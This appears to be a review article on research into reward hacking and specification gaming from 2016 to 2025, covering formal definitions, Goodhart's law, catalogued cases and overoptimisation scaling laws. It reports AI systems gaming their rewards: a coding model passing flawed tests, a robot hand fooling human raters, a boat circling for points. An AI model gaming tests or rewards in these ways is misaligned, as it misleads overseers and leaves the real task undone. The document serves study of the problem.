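# Research on reward hacking and specification gaming, 2016 to 2025

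## What is reward hacking, and how did it become a research problem?

Reward hacking happens when an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores well on the objective its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. In the best-known case, an AI system steering a boat in a video game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. Engineers had shared such stories for years, mostly as jokes or as bugs to fix. Between 2016 and 2020, a few papers and essays, mostly by researchers at Google and the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, established reward hacking as a research problem with a name, test environments and a catalogue of cases.

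### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The problem arises chiefly in reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to favour whatever behaviour earned the most reward over the whole run. The reward is the only specification of the task the agent receives. If a chess program earned reward for capturing pieces, training might well produce a program that captures pieces but loses games.

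Most goals do not come as numbers, so training optimises a measurable score called the proxy reward. The true reward is the score that would capture what the designer wants. Designers write some proxies by hand and infer others from human feedback. In an experiment, the true reward is a second score that the experimenter chooses to represent the goal.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. The proxy is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

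$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), even though the owner prefers the latter, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true one. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, but determining whether it is requires calculation.

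Proxy rewards rarely pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. The test is strict, as they acknowledge, because a proxy fails if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never lead to them.

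Later definitions use different criteria. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of the term. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the term to any single action whose proxy reward far exceeds its true reward. Strictly speaking, this describes an opportunity for reward hacking, whether or not any agent exploits it.

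Economists had run into the same problem long before. In 1975 Charles Goodhart remarked, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

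This can happen in more than one way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height and skill are only loosely correlated, so the tallest players will not be the best ones. A worse case arises when optimisation reaches conditions where the correlation never held, because behaviour there can change sharply and with little warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang formalised part of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), proving that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, optimising the measure further can harm the goal, while in milder cases it has no benefit.

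### Hacking, gaming and tampering

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks. The term covers reinforcement learning and also evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs by keeping the highest scorers in each generation. Most authors nonetheless use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. Strictly, reward hacking happens during training, where the reward shapes the policy, but the term is also used loosely for any cheating on a scored task.

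*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves the narrower term "reward tampering" for an agent that interferes with the process that produces its reward. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, and a program computes its reward as the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent would be tampering if it rewrote the program or fed it false information about where the rocks lay. The boat in the lagoon was not tampering, because it left the scoring program alone and exploited what the program measured.

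Reward tampering and specification gaming are not cleanly separate. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and point out that a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects show up in the state of the environment. Failing to penalise it is then another gap in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic-management system that is rewarded for satisfying its users. It could give them useful directions, or it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both raise the reward, and it is hard to say when the system stops serving users' preferences and starts manipulating them.

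### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The history starts in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. The researchers picked out five problems they thought were ready for experiments, including reward hacking. Theorists had already written about "wireheading", in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, and evolutionary algorithms had produced real cases, such as a circuit that was meant to keep time but instead picked up radio emissions from a nearby computer. The paper added an explanation of why such things keep happening.

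"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrates reward hacking with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can shut its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes to clean. The paper identifies six sources of such problems.

The most obvious source of reward hacking is that a cleaning robot can observe its goal only in part. The designer wants a clean office, but the reward has to depend on what the camera picks up, so the robot can increase its reward by blocking the camera. Goodhart's law is another source. A robot that cleans more ordinarily uses more bleach, so a designer might reward bleach consumption, and the robot might then pour bleach down the drain. Abstract rewards are a related problem, because a designer may have to train a neural network to recognise a concept like "clean", and such networks can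 give absurd answers to unusual inputs. If the robot found a scene that the network wrongly scored as spotless, it would have no reason to clean.

The remaining sources of reward hacking are system complexity, environmental embedding and feedback loops. More complicated systems contain more bugs, and more capable agents have more ways to reach them. In Super Mario, for instance, a player can run arbitrary code by making the right moves. Environmental embedding means that some physical device must compute the reward, so an agent able to act on that device can give itself any score. Amodei and colleagues find this especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person. Their example of a feedback loop is a program that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still, until a brief burst of clicks has led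 to permanent dominance.

The paper proposes ten remedies in three groups. One group makes the reward harder to fool. A second agent could search for situations that the first agent scores highly but a human would not. Designers could also combine several rewards, cap the maximum reward, or train a learned reward to resist deliberately misleading inputs. But one bad behaviour may defeat all the combined rewards at once, and a cap does not stop a cleaning robot from shutting its eyes to avoid seeing messes.

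Other approaches keep the agent from interfering with how its reward is produced. Designers might hide that process, make the agent indifferent to certain variables, penalise plans to replace the reward function, or freeze the function before the agent starts to act. Once the function is frozen, however, its errors can no longer be corrected through learning.

The last group is conventional engineering: formal verification, isolation of the reward program, and "trip wires", which are deliberate vulnerabilities that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them. Testing cannot catch every bug, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it.

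Amodei and colleagues argue that cases of reward hacking share general causes, which make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. They are answering a possible objection that the cases are largely unrelated mistakes by individual designers, who could fix them by choosing a better objective next time. They concede that in the simple systems of 2016, designers could often catch the problem in testing, and that a broken feedback loop in an advertising system cost only some temporary revenue.

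The argument that reward hacking is more than designer error is stronger for some of the six sources than for others. Even a skilled designer can't give a robot a complete view of an office or put its reward outside the physical world. But a bug in the reward program is somebody's mistake, and the paper itself recommends careful engineering to address it. In 2016 the argument also relied heavily on invented examples, including a robot that nobody had built.

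### The boat race

Six months later OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described a real case. OpenAI had been training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that it reflected the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

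The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally. Nothing in its training indicated that it was in a race, unlike the language models of 2025 that could describe a task correctly and still cheat on it.

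OpenAI suggested three remedies besides designing rewards more carefully. An agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's attempts, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough here, though an agent can learn to game human judges too. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for finishing, since that is usually the goal of racing games. OpenAI acknowledged that this inference could go wrong. An agent trained on games with little penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher.

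Within days, Krakovna (2016) recommended the example in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* as an entertaining and instructive demonstration of reward hacking. It is weak evidence, because the original post reports an average score but not how many training runs ended in the lagoon or what other agents did with the same game.

### A hidden measure of success

To study the problem in a laboratory, researchers needed to train an agent on one measure and score it on another that reflected what they wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments, built at DeepMind, that did this. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent trains on a visible reward function, while a performance function, hidden from the agent, measures how well it does what the designers intended. The paper calls a task a specification problem if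 the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same but the task is hard for other reasons.

One grid reproduces the boat race. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and the hidden score counts its net clockwise progress around the track. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow earns as much as going around the track. In another grid, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. If it steps onto the square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered. Leike and colleagues classify this as "reward gaming". Two years later, Everitt and colleagues classed corrupted observations of this sort as tampering, which suggests how unsettled the vocabulary was.

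The researchers trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. Both earned high visible reward but did badly on the hidden score because they moved back and forth on the arrow tile and stood under the bucket. This was expected, since neither algorithm had a mechanism that could have prevented it. The experiment also provides little evidence of how often such behavior occurs, because the team ran twenty random starts and discarded the worst-performing quarter to reduce the variance.

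This test is arguably unfair, because the agent cannot tell that the bucket is a trick rather than a clever sprinkler. Leike and colleagues agree, and say they made the tests unfair on purpose. They note that real designers also leave much of what they want unstated, and they hope for agents that follow the spirit of an objective. They also give a reason to prioritize specification problems. An agent that handles a robustness problem better earns more reward, so training encourages improvement, whereas a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it.

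### Collecting the cases

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, published a list of about 30 examples of specification gaming. She merged several earlier lists, invited submissions through a form, and kept only clear hacks, leaving out behaviour that was only surprising. One entry, from 1998, describes a program evolved to land aircraft in a simulator. It applied forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect landing score. By April 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues wrote their essay for DeepMind, the list had grown to around 60 examples. The list strengthened the 2016 reply to the sceptic, because explaining how to close each loophole is a less convincing answer when there are 60 of them than when there is one.

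The essay's main example is a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face. Stacking the bricks is difficult, so the arm turned the red brick upside down, which put the bottom face on top.

The essay judges this behaviour a success for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new and easy way to achieve its objective, but a failure of task design for someone who wants stacked bricks. The same inventiveness produced Move 37, the move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick and Move 37 on one spectrum. The two kinds of solution differ in whether the task was specified correctly, but they concede that they have no objective way to tell them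 apart.

They also respond to the complaint that many entries depend on simulator bugs, which the real world does not have. One simulated robot, for example, learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking. They argue that the designer's false assumption about how the simulated world works matters more than the bug itself. Designers of a real traffic system might likewise wrongly assume that its software has no security holes.

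In the original report of the Lego experiment, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) found that an agent starting with both bricks on the table learned nothing if it earned reward only for a finished stack. They added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for stacking. This technique, called reward shaping, created loopholes. One agent flipped the brick because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. Another held on to its brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The paper mentions these failures in only one sentence. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

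The list includes the flipped brick but not the 95.5 percent, which is reasonable for a list of failures. But nobody can use such a list to calculate how often agents exploit flawed rewards. That would require a count of all the agents that could have done so, including those that did the task properly, and no one submits those. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers similar stories from researchers in evolutionary computing. It presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions and describes them as a "greatest hits" collection. It also reports that most such surprises are never published, because researchers fix the bug and move on. The lists therefore favour striking cases but also miss many dull ones, and no one can tell which effect is larger.

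The essay's most important prediction is that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so correct specification becomes more important as algorithms improve. Sixty examples from different tasks, algorithms and decades cannot test this, because a test would need agents of different ability facing the same flawed reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) still described reward hacking as "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied", and set out to vary the agents' ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes later studies of deceptive AI on similar grounds. It compares them with the failed attempts to teach apes language, and asks researchers to rely less on anecdotes and to use proper control conditions.

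## Do more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more?

To test the prediction that better algorithms find more loopholes, Pan and colleagues gave agents of different ability the same flawed reward and scored them on a separate true reward. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in several cases the true reward dropped suddenly. But for four of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks did not lower the true reward, and later work has found a setting in which stronger models do better.

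### Nine flawed rewards

The agents work in four simulators. In a traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. In a COVID-19 simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent sees daily test results and moves social distancing rules up or down through five stages. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane. In a glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, choosing a dose every five minutes.

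Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns but gives one too much or too little weight. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity from the intended one, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto side streets.

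| Environment | Kind of flaw | Proxy | True reward fell with network size? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
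| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Counts health risk, not cost | Yes | No |

The researchers measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They also tried three other measures, each in one environment. Letting traffic agents choose their acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward. More random testing for COVID-19, which gave that agent better information, lowered it slightly. In both cases the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on the smooth-movement proxy first raised both rewards and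 then lowered the true one. That proxy had done no harm when only network size varied, so the "No" in the table does not mean that it is safe in general.

### The blocked on-ramp

The clearest case is a highway merge, where the designer wants short commutes but rewards the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let the car on the ramp join the highway, which slows the other traffic a little, while agents with larger networks keep the car stopped on the ramp.

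A hypothetical example shows why stopping on the ramp can earn a higher reward. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging lets all 11 travel at 24 metres per second, the average speed is 24. If the ramp car stops and the other ten travel at 30, the average rises to 300/11, or about 27.3, although the ramp car never arrives. Over a stretch of 1,200 metres, the ten highway drivers each save 10 seconds. But once the ramp car has waited more than 150 seconds, the average commute is longer than if it had merged, and it keeps getting longer.

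Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for an abrupt change of this kind, in which the agent adopts a different strategy at some network size and the true reward drops sharply. Such changes matter for safety because developers often forecast a system's behaviour from smaller versions of it. In this case, they would have expected slightly slower traffic and had no warning of a blocked ramp.

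The COVID-19 transition is easier to defend as policy. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored lower on the true reward because that reward also included a political penalty, on the grounds that people may resent restrictions when hospitals show no sign of trouble.

The insulin agent got worse gradually as its network grew. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. In Riverraid, by contrast, greater skill helped. The true reward was the game score, but the proxy rewarded a "pacifist run", which meant surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and passed more checkpoints,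 which earn points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

### Why correlation was not enough

Most of these proxies correlated strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this by running policies from early and late in training 30 times each, and found that the correlation was lower after training but still high. Only the highway merge with average speed as the proxy showed a negative correlation. The correlations were informative about hacking, since the most closely correlated proxies led to none and the negatively correlated one led to the most.

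A positive correlation between the two rewards did not prevent hacking, because the correlation is measured across runs of the same policy, whereas hacking is a difference between policies. For instance, a mild outbreak may raise both rewards under any COVID-19 policy, so a policy that is politically damaging in every run can still show a high correlation. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour also may not hold for the unusual behaviour that training may produce.

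*Correlated Proxies* demonstrated the second problem by rerunning the traffic, COVID-19 and glucose tasks. Under a policy that imitated human driving, higher speeds were correlated with shorter commutes. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour gave no evidence about what happens when a car does. This result is compatible with the negative correlation Pan and colleagues found, because the two teams sampled different policies, and one compared whole runs while the other compared single moments.

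When the researchers then optimised average speed without restraint, the true reward fell from about −2,280 under the human-like policy to −57,380. An agent trained directly on the true reward reached −930. The true reward also fell in the COVID-19 task, from −12.3 to −29.6. The team had tuned the training settings to ensure hacking occurred, so these figures show how much damage it can do but not how often it happens.

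### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

In a real city the true reward may be visible only occasionally, so Pan and colleagues asked whether a program could detect a harmful policy without it. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has five tasks from the traffic and COVID-19 simulators. Each task includes a trusted policy with acceptable results and 10 to 23 other policies to classify. The detectors compare the actions the trusted policy and an unknown policy would choose in the same situations, and flag large differences.

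The researchers measured detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Each of the three detectors in the main results scored below 60% on at least one task. One averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between action probabilities, and reached 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck but 45.2% on COVID-19. Another used the range of a different distance instead of its average, and reached 88.1% on COVID-19 but 57.1% on the traffic task with the scope error.

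These percentages are rough. The COVID-19 task has six bad policies and seven good ones, which makes 42 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by more than two points. One author also labelled the policies by hand, comparing each one's true reward with the others' and leaving out ambiguous cases. The benchmark appears to include the acceleration proxy, which did no harm in the main experiments, yet most policies in both misweighting tasks are labelled "problematic".

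Comparing policies by their actions may also be the wrong approach. In the glucose task, *Correlated Proxies* found that policies choosing very similar doses could produce very different blood sugar levels, because small differences add up. Penalising an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations improved on the starting policy's true reward in the traffic, COVID-19 and glucose tasks, but penalising unfamiliar actions brought no improvement in the COVID-19 and glucose tasks.

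Researchers can also question language models directly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming tests that contained three loopholes. Its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. During training, the researchers asked the model whether given solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them and how a wrong one might pass. Its answers predicted later hacking even while hacking was still rare, so this kind of questioning can give warning before true performance collapses.

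### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. Such a proxy would make detectors unnecessary, but Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are rare in environments with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem assumes that the available policies include an open set, roughly some policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. If neither reward is constant across the available policies, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does.

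The reason is geometric. Write $F^\pi(s,a)$ for how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later steps for less. The total reward is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

which is linear in those frequencies. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies always leaves room for that change.

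The theorem still holds when bad policies are excluded and only those within a fixed margin of the best score remain, however small the margin. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It does not extend to finite sets of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the result for finite sets by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line.

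Even with a finite list of plans, a proxy's safety can depend on small details. The cleaning robot has eight possible plans because it can clean or skip each of three rooms. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (two rooms, worth 2.5) higher than cleaning only the kitchen (one room, worth 3). A designer would need to know the true values to tell which case applied.

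These theorems do not cover capability, and the strict definition counts misrankings of behaviour that training may never produce. Under that definition, a proxy can be faulty just because it fails to reward good behaviour that the agent would never discover, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that optimised proxies with increasing force in thousands of small artificial environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The paper's explanation is that the possible frequencies with which an agent takes each action in each state form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation first moves through the interior in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. When it reaches a face,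 it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

The best policy for a proxy lies at a corner of the solid, so a slight change to the proxy can send training to a different corner and produce very different behaviour. This jump resembles a phase transition, but it comes from changing the reward rather than enlarging the agent. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. The rule worked in every experiment, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

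### How far the evidence reaches

Pan and colleagues used simulators and very small networks in their experiments. The trusted policy for the blocked-ramp task had a single hidden layer of four units. Later work suggests that the problem is not limited to small networks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited the 2017 gridworlds and concluded that hacking results from optimising a proxy with a capable model, not from particular training choices.

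A more serious limit is that the researchers chose what counted as the true reward. If that reward had left out political cost, the larger COVID-19 network would look like an improvement. The glucose result depends on treating cost as the goal and health as the proxy, whereas *Correlated Proxies* used patient health as the true reward and based the proxy on the cost of insulin. Without these two cases, three harmful proxies remain out of nine, all from the traffic simulator. They are enough to show that greater capability can make the effects of a flawed reward worse, but too few to show that it usually does.

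The harm was also mild compared with what some theoretical work describes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour remains safe. In their model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

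Evidence from language models is mixed. In OpenAI experiments, larger language-model policies did not overoptimise a learned reward more than smaller ones. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on tests they could see and tests they could not. Nearly all did well on the visible tests. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests, but the drop was smaller for models with more general knowledge. *SpecBench* calls this drop a reward hacking gap, but a weak agent may also fail hidden tests through lack of skill.

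## How far can a reward learned from human judgments be optimised?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked a person which of a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object looked better, and used the answers to train the hand. The hand learned to put itself in front of the camera, blocking the view of the object, which looked like a successful grasp even though it held nothing. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

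Learning a reward from human judgments was meant to spare designers from writing one by hand, but the learned reward is still a proxy. In later experiments, optimising such a reward improved the system up to a point and then often made it worse. That point depends partly on how much human feedback was used to learn the reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict the answers. If the network gives the two clips total scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

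$$P = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

If two behaviours have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on these scores. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The judgments of the simulated hand were mistaken, but a reward model can go wrong even when every judgment is right. In one test, Christiano and colleagues generated comparisons from a game's real score, but only at the beginning of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

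In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the reward learned from them. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

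### Measuring the amount of optimisation

To find out when optimisation goes too far, researchers need a measure of how much has taken place. The usual choice is KL divergence, which compares the optimised policy $\pi$ with the policy it started from, $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

The formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each response $y$ has become, then averages over the responses that the new policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy now gives only the kind of response that it used to give one time in a thousand, and the relative probabilities of those responses are unchanged, its KL divergence from the old policy is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

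The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. A language model writes $n$ responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses. In 2022 OpenAI reported that, in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses to get that far.

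Developers also use KL divergence to limit optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, and this penalty grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. It discouraged the policy from settling on a single type of response and kept its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

### The gold model and its proxies

Measuring the decline precisely would take a very large number of human judgments. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of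 these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising, as Goodhart's law would suggest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

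The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying different functional forms, and warn that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Formulas chosen to fit existing data can easily fail on new data, so the researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it by running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. Its predictions held, but the test was less severe than the sixtyfold increase in $n$ suggests, because $d$ rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

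An example with invented coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, shows what the best-of-n formula implies:

| Responses sampled ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. The reward peaks at a distance of $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which here corresponds to 147 samples, and by 60,000 samples a third of the gain has been lost. At twice the peak distance, the selected responses are no better on average than a single response chosen at random. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, regardless of the coefficients.

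### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As the proxies grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, and Gao and colleagues could predict the highest gold score a proxy of a given size would allow. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

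Policy size mattered less. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks trained on a flawed reward often did worse on the true objective, but here a policy with 6 billion parameters and one with 1.2 billion reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

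*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) complicates this result. The researchers trained policies of four sizes to write stories, using language models as judges. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the largest policy's score peaked at about step 130 of roughly 460, the next largest's at about step 320, and the two smallest's near the end. The largest policy also had the highest peak, and it may have peaked sooner only because it changed more with each training step. When the judges answered immediately, larger policies scored higher and did not decline early.

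The KL penalty was a weak safeguard in experiments by Gao and colleagues. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the training early would have. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Fresh feedback should do more, at least on paper. Suppose that developers divide the training into $k$ equal stretches and train a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, each stretch earns $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

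$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The extra reward, $\beta d\log k$, comes from retraining the reward model before the policy moves far. This is consistent with the long Pong rallies, which showed that a reward model needs new human judgments as the policy changes, but Gao and colleagues did not test the formula.

### Why noise does not explain the fall

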